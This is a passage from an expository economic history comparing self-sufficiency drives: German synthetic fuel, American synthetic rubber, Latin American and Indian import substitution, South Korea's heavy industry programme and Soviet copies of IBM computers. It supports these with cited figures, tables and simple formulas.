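Bütefisch put the cost of hydrogenated petrol at 240 to 250 marks a ton and of Fischer-Tropsch oil at 320. Brabag's accounts for 1943, in the Fischer-Tropsch Archive's *Production Data from Commercial Large Scale Operation*, show similar costs of 251 and 308. Brabag's Fischer-Tropsch plant used nearly six tons of brown-coal briquettes for each ton of product and lost 17 marks a ton. Krammer describes imported oil as several times cheaper than synthetic. The tariff gives an idea of the gap. By December 1936 the duty on petrol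 was 271 marks a ton (about 30 US cents a gallon), which was more than a hydrogenation plant spent on making it.

### How much of Germany's oil came from coal

Popular histories often credit synthetic fuel with about half of Germany's wartime oil. US Strategic Bombing Survey figures, reproduced in Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, support this if "synthetic" includes benzol and tar. Coke ovens made both as by-products and would have done so without a self-sufficiency drive. 429 Squadron's *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command* breaks down production by process, so both can be excluded. Although that table comes from a squadron history site, its 1943 figures are close to those Bütefisch gave his interrogators.

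| Millions of tons | 1938 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogenation and Fischer-Tropsch | n/a | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| All synthetic oil, with by-products | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Domestic crude oil | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Imports | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Total, with captured oil and stocks used | 7.1 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Synthetic share, with by-products | 23% | 44% | 41% | 52% | 54% |
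| Share from the two processes alone | n/a | 26% | 26% | 34% | 37% |

From 1940 to 1943, synthetic oil made up 48% of the total on the broad definition and about 31% on the narrow one. The narrow figure is approximate because the two tables may treat refining losses differently. In 1944, during the bombing, the two processes yielded only 2.2 million tons.

A self-sufficiency rate counts only the fuel people use, so these shares would have been lower if German civilians had kept using as much petrol as they did when the war began. Their consumption fell from about 200,000 tons a month to less than 24,000 in 1944. Many vehicles, including at least fifty Tiger tanks, ran on gas from wood-burning generators.

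Germany also depended on American technology for its best fuel. Tetraethyl lead raises the octane number of petrol, and in 1944 I.G. Farben acknowledged that it could make the additive only because Americans had set up the plants shortly before the war. In 1938 a company half-owned by Standard Oil of New Jersey built a plant in Germany to produce 150,000 tons of high-octane aviation fuel a year. American officials had some control over such transfers. According to another document from the trial, the War Department in Washington approved one fuel licence only after long deliberation. If it had refused, German aircraft would probably have flown on worse petrol, however much coal the country mined.

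### Forced labour and bombing

In October 1942 officials learned that half of the oil industry's 110,000 workers had left within six months. Many were foreigners whom recruiters had pressured into signing up. According to the minutes, the officials decided to bring in people from the occupied east "who could not run away". By September 1944, Krammer reports, the industry was using 34,000 slave labourers, who made up at least 30% of its workforce. I.G. Farben also built a plant at Auschwitz. At Nuremberg, managers from that plant and other firms complained that it had been hard to keep up production with starved and tubercular workers. Brabag's cost figures for 1943 exclude nearly all of the suffering of such workers.

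The drive had also concentrated Germany's fuel supply in a few places. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) found that all of the country's aviation petrol came from thirteen synthetic plants and three smaller ones that opened in 1944. American bombers first hit them in force on 12 May 1944. The plants' output fell from 310,000 tons of fuel a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation petrol output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

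The German government assigned as many as 350,000 men to repairing the plants, dispersing them and building new ones underground. The Leuna plant was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, but bombers returned 21 times, and it averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Ball-bearing makers had survived similar raids by spreading their machines across many sites. Hydrogenation plants were harder to disperse because their pipes, compressors and pressure vessels were all connected, and the fuel industry's dispersal was still unfinished when Germany surrendered.

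The damage spread to other industries that relied on the fuel plants for inputs. The largest synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, took its hydrogen from Leuna and stopped when Leuna did. By the end of 1944 German rubber output was about a sixth of its peak. The fuel plants had also supplied much of the nitrogen for explosives, so munitions workers began stretching the explosive in shells with rock salt.

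Krammer argues that bombing defeated the fuel industry mainly by wrecking transport, since the plants lost only 13% of their capacity. Stokes objects that lost production mattered too, and Bütefisch thought it mattered far more. The monthly output figures support Stokes and Bütefisch. A plant that keeps most of its equipment can still produce nothing if a few essential parts are broken. For war production as a whole, Harrison and Voth's *War of attrition* (2024) attributes the final collapse to the railways, but that collapse came later in the year.

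### Rubber in the United States

Americans used about 600,000 tons of natural rubber in a normal year, according to Wilson's *The Present Status of Our Rubber Supply*, and roughly 30% more in 1941. In early 1942 Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies and cut off about nine-tenths of the American supply, a loss of some 540,000 tons a year at the normal rate of use, or 700,000 at the 1941 rate. A military board had already listed rubber among fourteen strategic materials in 1940, as *Rubber Famine* (2025) notes, but the government's stockpile was small. In 1942 Congress put 45 million dollars into an emergency programme based largely on guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but the programme came too late to help much.

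The chemistry of synthetic rubber already existed, and much of it was German. I.G. Farben had developed Buna S, a rubber made by joining two simple chemicals, butadiene and styrene, into long chains. Standard Oil had a long series of agreements with I.G. Farben, but the German company insisted during the war that it had never given the Americans technical information on buna. It had obvious reasons to say so, but if the claim was true, the Americans had to work out much of the manufacturing for themselves. They had started by August 1940, when chemical, oil and rubber companies brought federal officials preliminary engineering plans for plants to make 100,000 tons a year. Nobody had yet settled which synthetic rubber was best for tyres, and the government put off large-scale building.

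After Pearl Harbor, the US government paid for almost all of the synthetic rubber programme. It chose one main recipe, a version of Buna S that it named GR-S, and stopped accepting changes in technology in the summer of 1942. By about 1943 it controlled around 51 plants, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). Histories of the programme usually put the investment at about $700 million. TIME's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* (1943) reported that the programme produced its first rubber in May 1942.

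Meanwhile the country had to make its tyres last. The Rubber Survey Committee, under the financier Bernard Baruch, recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year per car. It also called for nationwide petrol rationing, mainly to save rubber.

| Year | GR-S output, long tons |
|---|---|
| 1941 | about 230 |
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
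| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

The figures from 1942 onward come from a teaching site, the Polymer Science Learning Center. ICIS gives the same figure for 1945 but 3,271 tons for 1942, so one source probably has two digits swapped. GR-S output equalled 30% of normal peacetime rubber use in 1943 and 112% in 1944. The drive therefore began to supply most of the country's rubber between two and three years after the cutoff. Heavy truck tyres still needed some natural rubber, because GR-S overheated under load. *Rubber Famine* argues that the shortage during the wait helped lower productivity in American manufacturing.

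### Why the American drive got further

Germany also had a rubber drive, which went much better than its fuel drive. The Bombing Survey found that the country entered the war with rubber stocks for two or three months at most and then imported very little. Four synthetic plants, one of them a small pilot plant, made about 12,000 tons a month at their peak. The Survey found no sign that a lack of rubber had limited war production or the army's movements before the war ended. The same government and the same chemical company came close to replacing imported rubber but fell far short on fuel, so much of the difference between the German and American results comes from the materials. Fuel is needed in larger quantities because engines burn it at once, while a tyre lasts for months or years. Germany's 1943 output of coal-based fuel did not meet its needs, even though it weighed about five times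 as much as the United States' 1945 output of GR-S.

Neither drive could have succeeded without prior knowledge. The American program also looks faster than it was, because Germans had already done much of the early work on Buna S. But a lack of prior knowledge cannot explain why Germany fell short, since it was ahead in both fields.

Raw materials gave the Americans a moderate advantage. Germany had plenty of coal, but turning it into petrol took very high pressure and several tons of coal for each ton of fuel. American plants could make butadiene from either petroleum or grain alcohol, which helped when one route was delayed. In 1944 three alcohol plants made 361,000 tons of butadiene, more than one and a half times their design capacity.

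The effect of pooling patents is harder to judge, because no one ran the programme without it. A historian of the industry quoted by ICIS considers the wartime sharing of patents unique, and it must have saved some negotiation. Yet licence fees do not seem to have held Germany back, since they came to about 3 of the 331 marks that Brabag's Fischer-Tropsch plant spent per ton. Shared experience probably mattered more, because several American companies were running plants to the same recipe and could learn from each other's mistakes.

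Total industrial capacity looks like the strongest of the four causes. Around 1939 the United States produced 164 million tons of oil a year, about twenty times Germany's supply, and it needed less than a million tons of rubber. American industry could provide the steel, compressors and engineers for the rubber plants while also supplying the war. In Germany the fuel plants competed with rearmament for steel and workers from the beginning. American plants were also out of reach of enemy bombers.

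Urgency seems to save a great deal of time when the obstacle is reluctance to spend, but much less when factories and workers are already fully occupied. American companies had engineering plans in 1940 and made about 230 tons of general-purpose rubber in 1941. Three years later, many of the same companies were making nearly 3,000 times as much. They had learned a good deal, but the biggest change was that the government stopped hesitating and paid for the plants. Hitler was at least as impatient in 1936 and cared even less about cost, but German mills were not making enough steel to carry out his order, and the 18 months it allowed became years.

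The Allies banned German synthetic fuel in 1945, and West Germany lifted the last restrictions on coal hydrogenation in 1951. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis* reports that the plants at Scholven, Gelsenberg and Wesseling had switched to refining crude oil by then. American factories went on making synthetic rubber after the war, and in 1955 the government sold most of its rubber plants to private companies.

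## Import substitution in Latin America, India and South Korea

Germany and the United States replaced materials that war had cut off or might cut off. After 1945, governments in Latin America and Asia tried to replace a much wider range of imports in peacetime, from shoes to trucks and steel. Many were short of foreign exchange, the dollars and other hard currencies they needed to pay foreign suppliers. By 1960 Mexican factories supplied almost all of the country's consumer goods, but Mexico still imported more than half of its machinery. South Korea already exported manufactured goods when it started its drive for heavy industry in 1973.

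### Prebisch's case

The policy's best-known advocate was the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who led the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America until 1963. In a 1950 report, he noted that Latin America sold food and raw materials and bought manufactured goods. As people grow richer, their spending on manufactured goods rises faster than their spending on food. Prebisch therefore expected the prices of farm and mine products to fall relative to those of machines, so a country would have to export more and more wheat for each tractor. If exports could not pay for every import a growing country wanted, the government had to choose among those imports.

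*The Rise and Fall of Import Substitution* (Irwin 2020) shows that Prebisch at first wanted to change what countries imported, without necessarily reducing the total. Domestic factories would make consumer goods, and the dollars saved would buy capital goods they could not make. Prebisch rejected self-sufficiency as a goal and always wanted more exports. He also warned in his 1950 report that protection could create too many small, inefficient factories.

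Neither Prebisch nor the other leading advocates explained how to tell which industries deserved protection. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal thought a poor country should make whatever it could at a cost "not too much higher" than the import price, but he never specified an acceptable difference. Governments acted without such guidance because the two world wars and the Depression had already cut off many imports or made them too expensive. Prebisch later admitted that the 1950 report partly supplied a theory for what the larger Latin American countries were already doing.

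Governments used four main tools:

- Tariffs taxed imports, usually at higher rates the closer a product was to its finished form.
- Quotas and licences limited the quantity of a good that anyone could import. Some governments refused a licence for any product that a domestic firm also made.
- Exchange controls made importers apply to the state for foreign currency. Often the state sold dollars cheaply to a firm buying machines and charged more to one buying perfume.
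- State firms and state development banks built or financed steelworks and other heavy industries that private investors avoided.

According to Pursell, Kishor and Gupta (2007), India's trade policies after independence made its manufacturing among the most protected in the world. India relied heavily on quotas, which for years virtually ruled out imports of a product once officials recognized a local substitute. A firm also needed government permission to open a factory, expand it or switch to another product.

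Import quotas lead to wasted effort and corruption that tariffs mostly avoid. Suppose an imported motor costs 100 dollars and a quota makes motors so scarce that they sell for 180. An 80% tariff would raise the price just as much, but the government would collect the extra 80 dollars. Under the quota, the holder of the import licence keeps that money. Firms therefore spend effort on winning licences, and some bribe officials. Myrdal called the results "cancerous tumors of partiality and corruption", yet expected poor countries to go on using quotas because they had so little foreign exchange.

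### Effective protection

A tariff on a finished product says little about how much help its maker gets. The maker keeps only what is left of the price after paying for materials. That remainder, called value added, covers wages, profits and wear on machines. The effective rate of protection is the percentage by which protection lets a domestic producer's value added exceed value added at world prices:

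$$e = \frac{t_o - a\,t_i}{1 - a}$$

Here $t_o$ is the tariff on the output, $t_i$ the tariff on the inputs and $a$ the share of inputs in the product's world price.

Take a coat that costs 100 pesos on the world market, of which 60 pay for cloth and 40 for making it up. With a 50% tariff on coats, a domestic firm can charge 150. A 10% tariff on cloth raises its materials bill to 66. It has 84 pesos left for the work that a foreign firm does for 40:

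$$e = \frac{0.50 - 0.6 \times 0.10}{1 - 0.6} = 1.10$$

The effective rate is 110%, so the domestic firm can spend more than twice as much as a foreign firm on making the coat and still stay in business.

Small tariffs can give producers high protection when they add little value to imported inputs. Balassa (1970), in *Industrial Protection in Developing Countries*, describes medicines that Central American countries imported in bulk without duty and then packaged. The bulk drug made up 90% of the packaged product's world price, so a 15% tariff on the packaged product gave the packagers 150% effective protection.

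The same protection penalizes exporters. If the coat maker sells abroad, it gets the world price of 100 pesos but still pays 66 for cloth. That leaves 34 pesos for work that costs its rivals 40, an effective rate of protection of minus 15%. The firm can earn 84 pesos on a coat sold at home but only 34 on one sold abroad, so it will probably make little effort to export.

Balassa's project at the World Bank measured these rates for manufacturing as a whole. *Results of Favoring Manufacturing* (2013) reproduces the figures: 26% in Mexico in 1960, 61% in the Philippines in 1965, 113% in Brazil in 1966, 182% in Chile in 1961 and 271% in Pakistan in 1963. The figures are rough; Donges, in *A Comparative Survey of Industrialization Policies in Fifteen Semi-Industrial Countries*, puts Brazil's 1966 rate at 181%. Part of the gap may come from tariffs so high that no one imported the product, in which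 case the domestic price could be well below the import price plus the tariff.

In 1965 the economists Ronald Soligo and Joseph Stern calculated that many Pakistani industries had negative value added at world prices. The materials these industries used were worth more on the world market than the goods they made, so Pakistan would have had more to spend if it had closed those factories and imported the goods.

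A country could have high protection and still export successfully. Donges reports an average effective rate of protection of 144% for Taiwan in 1966, when its manufactured exports were growing by over 20% a year. Taiwan's government also gave exporters tax concessions and refunded the duties on their materials. Latin American governments did little of this until the 1960s.

### What home-made goods cost

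*International Price Comparisons of Selected Capital Goods Industries* (De Vries, 1972) used World Bank field visits to compare domestic and foreign prices around 1966. The last column below shows how much of the domestic price premium would have remained if the domestic maker had paid world prices for all its materials.

| Product and country | Price premium | Premium with materials at world prices |
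|---|---|---|
| Small truck, Brazil | 28% | 2% |
| Small truck, Mexico | 52% | −10% |
| Small truck, Argentina | 80% | 17% |
| Road roller, Mexico | 43% | 29% |
| 50 kVA transformer, Pakistan | 78% | 50% |
| Diesel engine (225/280 hp), Argentina | 99% | 71% |
| Tractor, Argentina | 207% | 114% |

Some of the domestic prices include taxes, which makes the premiums look larger, and firms quoted different prices to different customers. In the truck figures, Brazilian and Mexican makers did their own part of the work at about the same cost as foreign makers, or at a lower cost, and nearly all of the premium came from materials and parts.

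Domestic parts for these trucks cost between 1.5 and 2.7 times the world price. Imported parts were also expensive, at 2 to 2.4 times what foreign manufacturers paid, partly because of duties and small orders. De Vries adds that the foreign parent company often controlled the price of the parts, and might charge a higher premium as the local factory bought fewer of them. A government that replaced half of an imported kit therefore saved less than half of its cost.

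The last imported parts were the most expensive to replace. Balassa reports that a car assembled in Brazil from imported parts cost 6% more than it should have, while one with the 99% domestic content required by the Brazilian government cost 71% more. Assembly needs only a fairly simple plant, but making engines and body panels needs expensive equipment that is economical only at large volumes.

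Few of the factories built to replace imports produced enough to bring their costs down. In the late 1960s, ninety firms in eight Latin American countries made a total of 600,000 cars and trucks a year, or about 6,700 each. Argentina alone had 13 carmakers building 68 models. Its government and others had shut out foreign cars and then licensed many firms in the hope that they would compete, which divided small markets further. In steel, a plant making 250,000 tons a year had costs per ton a third higher than one making a million tons.

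Exports would have allowed longer production runs. Austria and Argentina had home markets of similar size for heavy electrical equipment, but Austrian makers exported two-thirds of their output while Argentine makers exported none. Prebisch saw the problem by the mid-1950s and proposed a Latin American common market to keep each country from building its own steel, car and machinery industries behind its own tariff wall. Governments made little progress towards a common market before the 1960s.

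### From imported shoes to imported machines

Economists called replacing imported simple consumer goods the easy stage. Shoes and cloth need little capital and few specialized suppliers, and a small factory can make them almost as cheaply as a large one. Output grows quickly while domestic firms take over the existing market. Once they have all of it, they can grow only as fast as their customers' spending.

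*Industry and Trade in Some Developing Countries* (1970), by the economists Ian Little, Tibor Scitovsky and Maurice Scott, recorded what remained to be replaced. Baer, in *Import Substitution and Industrialization in Latin America*, reprints its figures for imports as a share of each country's total supply:

| | Consumer goods | Intermediate goods | Capital goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1949 | 9.0% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
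| Brazil, 1955 | 2.9% | 17.9% | 43.2% |
| Brazil, 1959 | 1.9% | 11.7% | 32.9% |
| Brazil, 1964 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Mexico, 1950 | 2.4% | 13.2% | 66.5% |
| Mexico, 1960 | 1.3% | 10.4% | 54.9% |
| Mexico, 1965 | n/a | 9.9% | 59.8% |

Intermediate goods are materials and parts, such as steel and chemicals. Mexico had finished the easy stage of import substitution by 1950, but fifteen years later it still imported about three-fifths of its capital goods. Brazil had a larger market and a government determined to carry out every stage of production at home. It cut the imported share of capital goods from 64% to 10% in fifteen years, which was fast even by the standards of the wartime drives. These figures count only where the final product was made, so a Brazilian lathe is domestic even if its bearings are imported. Brazil later extended the policy to computers.

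Total imports fell at first, then stopped falling. Argentina's fell from 17.8% of its output in 1928 to 5.8% in 1957 and 1958, then rose to 7.1% in 1962. The remaining imports were mostly fuel, materials, parts and machines that factories could not run without. Prebisch's own commission concluded in a 1950s survey that import substitution "changes, rather than reduces, the demand for imports."

This made a shortage of foreign exchange much more damaging. For example, a country might earn 100 million dollars from exports and spend 40 million on imported consumer goods and 60 million on imported materials and machines. If its exports fell by 20 million, it could halve its imports of consumer goods and keep every factory running. Once domestic factories made all the consumer goods, the country might spend the whole 100 million on imported materials and parts. If these had no substitutes and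 made up a tenth of the value of factory output, the same fall in exports would reduce output by 200 million dollars.

In earlier decades a fall in exports had helped domestic manufacturers by keeping foreign competitors out, but by the 1960s it could close their factories. Baer called this "a new and more dangerous dependency relationship" with the industrial countries and reported that Argentina and Colombia had already been through recessions of this kind.

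High import barriers also held down export earnings. Tariffs raised exporters' costs, and the barriers let governments overvalue their currencies, which made exports expensive. Argentina's major exports rose only 2% between the mid-1930s and the mid-1960s, while world exports of the same products more than doubled, so slow demand cannot explain the weak growth. In the late 1960s, traditional food and raw materials still made up over 90% of exports from both Argentina and Brazil, so the new industries earned hardly any of the dollars they used.

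### What the policy achieved

Latin America's industrial output grew by 6.3% a year in the 1950s and 5.4% a year from 1960 to 1968, while its total output grew by 4.7% and 4.5%. The population was growing by nearly 3% a year, so output per head rose by somewhat less than 2%. Balassa put the average growth of developing countries in this period at barely 4%, and that of the export-oriented ones at 8 to 10%. Latin America therefore grew slightly faster than the average developing country and much more slowly than South Korea or Taiwan.

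Baer accepted many of the criticisms but thought the critics were comparing the policy with an alternative that had not been available. He argued that the United States and Europe were unwilling to let their textile industries shrink to make room for imports from poor countries. He also argued that foreign carmakers came to Brazil for its protected market, and that few would have come if the government had required them to export 40 to 50% of their output from the start. Both points are partly persuasive, although Taiwan and South Korea managed to sell to rich countries in the same decade.

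Baer also complained that economists measured how well countries used their workers and machines but rarely whether the workers were improving. The truck figures suggest that some were. By 1966, after at most a couple of decades of substantial car and truck production, Mexican and Brazilian plants could have matched foreign costs if their parts had been cheaper. That skill would still have been useful without the tariff.

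Bruton (1998), in *A Reconsideration of Import Substitution*, nevertheless regards the lack of learning as the policy's main failure. Protected firms had little need to improve, so the country did not develop the habit of solving its own technical problems. But Bruton thinks an economy can also be too open, because a country that buys every solution abroad also learns little. The ideal would be to protect learning without penalizing exports. Bruton's account fits the evidence fairly well. A protected firm had to learn enough to make a product, but after that it could profit comfortably without improving it. Balassa found that quality in highly protected industries had often declined. In Brazil and Chile, long-established consumer-goods industries generally had more protection than the new machinery industries, the reverse of what one would expect if protection were meant to help new industries.

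Hirschman recalls in *Political Economy of Import-Substitution* that in 1960 the Brazilian economist Celso Furtado celebrated the "transfer of decision centers" from abroad to Brazil. By the mid-1960s Furtado, Prebisch and most other supporters of import substitution were disappointed. Hirschman, an early critic, suspected that the disappointment had become as exaggerated as the earlier enthusiasm.

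Irwin attributes the loss of intellectual support for import substitution mostly to evidence. Studies of individual countries found that import-substituting industries often used a great deal of the foreign exchange they were meant to save. Measured rates of effective protection varied widely between industries for no apparent economic reason. World trade was growing faster than Prebisch had expected, and countries that encouraged exports were visibly doing better.

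Governments moved much more slowly. In *Trade and Industrialisation Revisited*, Little recalls that the 1970 book seemed to have no influence on most developing countries' policies for a decade, and that only Chile wholly adopted its recommendation of a low, uniform tariff. Owners of protected firms resisted change, and opening the economy would have closed some factories at once. The debt crisis of the 1980s forced many governments to change policy, because they could no longer borrow dollars and had to earn them. *The Trade Reform Wave of 1985-1995* (Irwin, 2022) describes how developing countries dismantled import quotas and gave up overvalued currencies during that decade. India reformed cautiously and often backtracked, but by 2007 its average tariff on manufactured goods was only slightly above China's and South Korea's.

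### South Korea's heavy industry drive

South Korea began its drive for military reasons, after President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies would have to provide more of their own defence. This raised the prospect of American troops leaving. North Korea had spent the 1960s building an arms industry, while South Korea had none. According to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025), the South Korean government's early attempts to make arms had failed partly because the metal and components were not good enough. It therefore decided to first produce the materials and machinery needed to make weapons, which it could also sell to civilian customers.

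In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee announced the heavy and chemical industry drive, which covered steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Planners borrowed parts of it from a Japanese plan for 1958 to 1968, reasoning that South Korea could probably follow the same path.

In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked finance for an integrated steel mill, and the World Bank concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The International Monetary Fund and several European governments refused loans for other early projects. The drive could begin in earnest only after the government found foreign capital elsewhere and Park took dictatorial powers in late 1972.

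The state controlled the banks. About half of all domestic credit was in "policy loans", which had longer repayment periods than ordinary loans and interest rates about 5 percentage points lower. Firms in the chosen industries could also take a five-year tax holiday or deduct 8% of their spending on machinery from their tax bill.

South Korea's government wanted the country to learn to make steel, ships and components first, while still relying on foreign machines and designs. It exempted heavy industry from up to 100% of import duties, and one estimate puts the average exemption for key industries at 80%. Tariffs on the goods these industries sold do not seem to have risen much. *Engineering Economy* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the economy, with very high tariffs on consumer goods and very low ones on the capital goods that industry had to import. *From catch-up to frontier*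 (2024) reports that Korean firms also imported and imitated foreign technology.

Exports paid for this, so a Korean factory could rely on foreign machines, as a Mexican one did, with less risk of stopping for lack of dollars. The government had set export targets since 1962, and until 1973 it had rewarded exports in all industries about equally. Planners now counted on foreign customers to buy the output of plants that were too large for the domestic market, which kept costs lower than Argentina's carmakers could achieve. The state also supported several chaebols, the large family-run business groups, in the same market, so that each had domestic rivals even where imports were scarce.

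### What Lane measured

Whether the drive worked is harder to establish than it sounds, because nearly everything in South Korea was growing. Lane compared industries that the drive's laws named with manufacturing industries that they did not, before and after 1973. The method is called difference-in-differences. If an untargeted industry triples its output and a targeted one grows sixfold, the method credits the drive with the extra doubling. The estimates come from an equation of this form, leaving out the control variables:

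$$\ln y_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \sum_{j \neq 1972} \beta_j \,(\text{Targeted}_i \times \text{Year}_{jt}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is an outcome, such as output, for industry $i$ in year $t$. $\alpha_i$ removes permanent differences between industries, and $\tau_t$ removes whatever affected all of them in a given year, such as an oil shock. Each $\beta_j$ is the gap between targeted and untargeted industries in year $j$, minus the gap in 1972. If the two groups were on similar paths before 1973, the $\beta_j$ for those years should be close to zero. The error term $\varepsilon_{it}$ covers everything else.

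Lane assembled the data from industrial surveys covering 1967 to 1986, so they include seven years after Park's assassination in October 1979, when the new government began to withdraw the subsidies.

Targeted industries expanded their output over 100% more than untargeted ones, and their output per worker was more than 15% higher. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to achieve a comparative advantage, meaning that the product made up a larger share of Korea's exports than of the world's. This last effect took time to appear, so an assessment of the drive in 1979 would have missed some of its results. The targeted industries kept their larger share of manufacturing after the cheap loans ended.

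Industries that bought heavily from the targeted ones, such as steel users, also grew and became more competitive abroad after 1979. Lane found much less benefit for the targeted industries' own suppliers. This roughly fits the drive's design, which concentrated on basic materials and let firms import their equipment.

Planners may have chosen industries that were about to grow anyway. The lenders' refusals are some evidence against this, though lenders can misjudge an industry's prospects. Lane's comparison with the same industries in other countries is a better check, because it would show whether heavy industry was booming everywhere. Part of the targeted industries' apparent advantage could also have come from cheap steel loans depriving other firms of credit and holding them back, but Lane found no sign that the drive reduced investment in untargeted industries.

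Earlier studies were less favourable. A 1990 study argued that the drive had hurt South Korea's exports relative to those of similar economies, and a 1996 study found that the more protected Korean industries had lower productivity growth. The 1996 result does not necessarily conflict with Lane's, because the drive relied much more on cheap credit than on protection from imports.

Even if Lane's estimates are right, they do not establish that the drive was worth its cost. Because they compare industries, they can show that steel and shipbuilding pulled ahead of textiles, but not whether South Koreans gained more than they gave up through the subsidized loans and lost tax revenue. They also cannot show how much the country would have grown if it had kept its earlier policy of rewarding exports in every industry.

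## Soviet and Brazilian attempts to build their own computers

Computers improved so quickly that a copy could be out of date before the first customer used it, whereas a factory with a ten-year-old design could still make good tractors or rubber. In 1967 the Soviet Union decided to copy a family of IBM machines. It had several models working by 1973, but IBM had already brought out their successors. Brazil kept foreign small computers out of its market from 1977 to 1992, and its own firms' machines stayed three to five years behind foreign ones.

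### The decision to copy IBM

The first Soviet stored-program computer began working in 1951, less than a year after its American counterpart, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*. By the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making or preparing to make about a dozen models, most of which could not run each other's programs. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) adds that even two computers of the same model were rarely identical, so a program written at one site was often useless at another.

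IBM's System/360, on sale from 1965, was a family of small and large computers that all ran the same programs. Soviet planners wanted a similar family, which took the name ES, from the Russian for "unified system". The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, a former chief designer of the series, dates the main decision to 27 January 1967, when a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that a program relies on. Soviet engineers could design their own circuits and still run IBM's programs, as long as the circuits executed the same instructions. The government assigned the work to institutes in December 1967 but went on arguing about the choice until December 1969.

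The main argument for copying was software. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn told officials that the Soviet stock of programs was roughly where the American one had been in 1960. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody was seriously trying to write a Soviet operating system to match IBM's. Translated IBM manuals, however, were on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops.

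Opponents feared losing the country's own design work. The BESM-6, from S. A. Lebedev's institute in Moscow, was about as fast as the second-largest machine planned for the new family. Lebedev also saw little use in compatibility, because he expected small and large computers to do different jobs. Another leading designer, B. I. Rameev, wanted to follow similar British and German machines instead, since their makers were willing to help. He left the project when he lost the argument.

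Przhijalkovskiy writes that almost every organisation involved supported the IBM design in 1967 and that none proposed an alternative. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025), which draws on declassified archives, concludes that leading scientists did propose alternatives and that the authorities ignored them. The archival account is probably more reliable on this point, since Przhijalkovskiy was defending his own life's work. Another option would not necessarily have worked better, though, because any original design would have needed new software that took years to write.

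### What the copy cost

In 1967 Dorodnitsyn estimated that the programme would cost 10 billion rubles, or 13.8 billion dollars at the official exchange rate. IBM had developed the original for about 5 billion dollars, though the use of the official rate makes the comparison rough. Five East European countries joined, some of them reluctantly because they already held licences for incompatible Western designs. By Soviet count, the project involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants, compared with about 172,000 people in the whole American computer industry in 1972.

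The first model, the ES-1020, passed its tests in 1971, and three larger ones followed by 1973. Soviet statements suggested a goal of 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but by mid-1973 the country had built only several dozen. The CIA calculated that 3,000 small systems would need 50 to 60 million chips, while total Soviet output in 1972 was 30 to 40 million, and the armed forces wanted many of those. The systems would also need about 10,000 magnetic disk units, and the country made almost none. The Minsk factory therefore kept making an obsolete model. An ES-1030 cost 1.24 million dollars at the official rate, about five times as much as the nearest IBM equivalent.

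IBM's software also proved harder to adapt than planners had expected, but by 1984 the Soviet bloc was probably using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

### Why the lag did not close

Suppose a foreign machine has been on sale for $a$ years when a country starts to copy it, and the copy takes $d$ years. On release, the copy's frontier lag is

$$L = a + d$$

System/360 was about two years old in January 1967, and the Soviet Union needed about six more years to get several models of its copy ready, a total lag of about eight years. The copies did not match the best machines on sale because IBM had introduced System/370 in the meantime.

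The lag then grows by a year every year until the next copy appears. Soviet factories delivered their first machines modelled on System/370 in about 1977. Until then, customers were still buying the equivalent of a 1965 computer, so the lag had reached twelve years. The new copies cut it to seven or eight years, and then it began to grow again. A country that always starts two years late and takes six years to finish will be eight years behind at every release, however much its computers improve.

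| First Soviet production | Soviet machine | American model | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Ural-1 | IBM 650 | 1 |
| 1962 | Ural-4 | IBM 702 | 7 |
| 1964 | Nairi-1 | IBM 1620 | 4 |
| 1966 | BESM-6 | IBM 7094 | 4 |
| 1972–73 | First ES series | System/360 | 6–8 |
| From about 1977 | Second ES series | System/370 | 7–8 |

The last row comes from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) and the others from *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*. The CIA thought the typical user was about four years further behind than the dates suggest, because Soviet machines were scarcer, less reliable and worse value. In 1984 the lag was four to six years for minicomputers but about ten for magnetic disks.

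Copying did not reduce the Soviet lag, and some Soviet-designed machines of the 1960s were less far behind than the copies that followed. But the figures are not enough to establish whether an original Soviet family would have arrived sooner than the copied ES series. The Soviet-designed Ural-4 was seven years behind, and the ES series needed chips and disks that the country had barely begun to make.

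### Why chips were harder to copy

Another CIA assessment found that the Soviets had more trouble mass-producing computers and their parts, and getting them widely used, than designing them. This was especially true of chips, because a microscope shows a chip's pattern but not the temperatures, timings and gas purities used to make it. Engineers have to find those by trial and error. The Putilov works had a similar problem with the Fordson tractor, which it could measure without learning how to make the steel.

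Small mistakes add up, because making a chip takes many steps and a fault at any one of them can ruin it. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If a process has 100 steps and 99% of the chips survive each one, the yield is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

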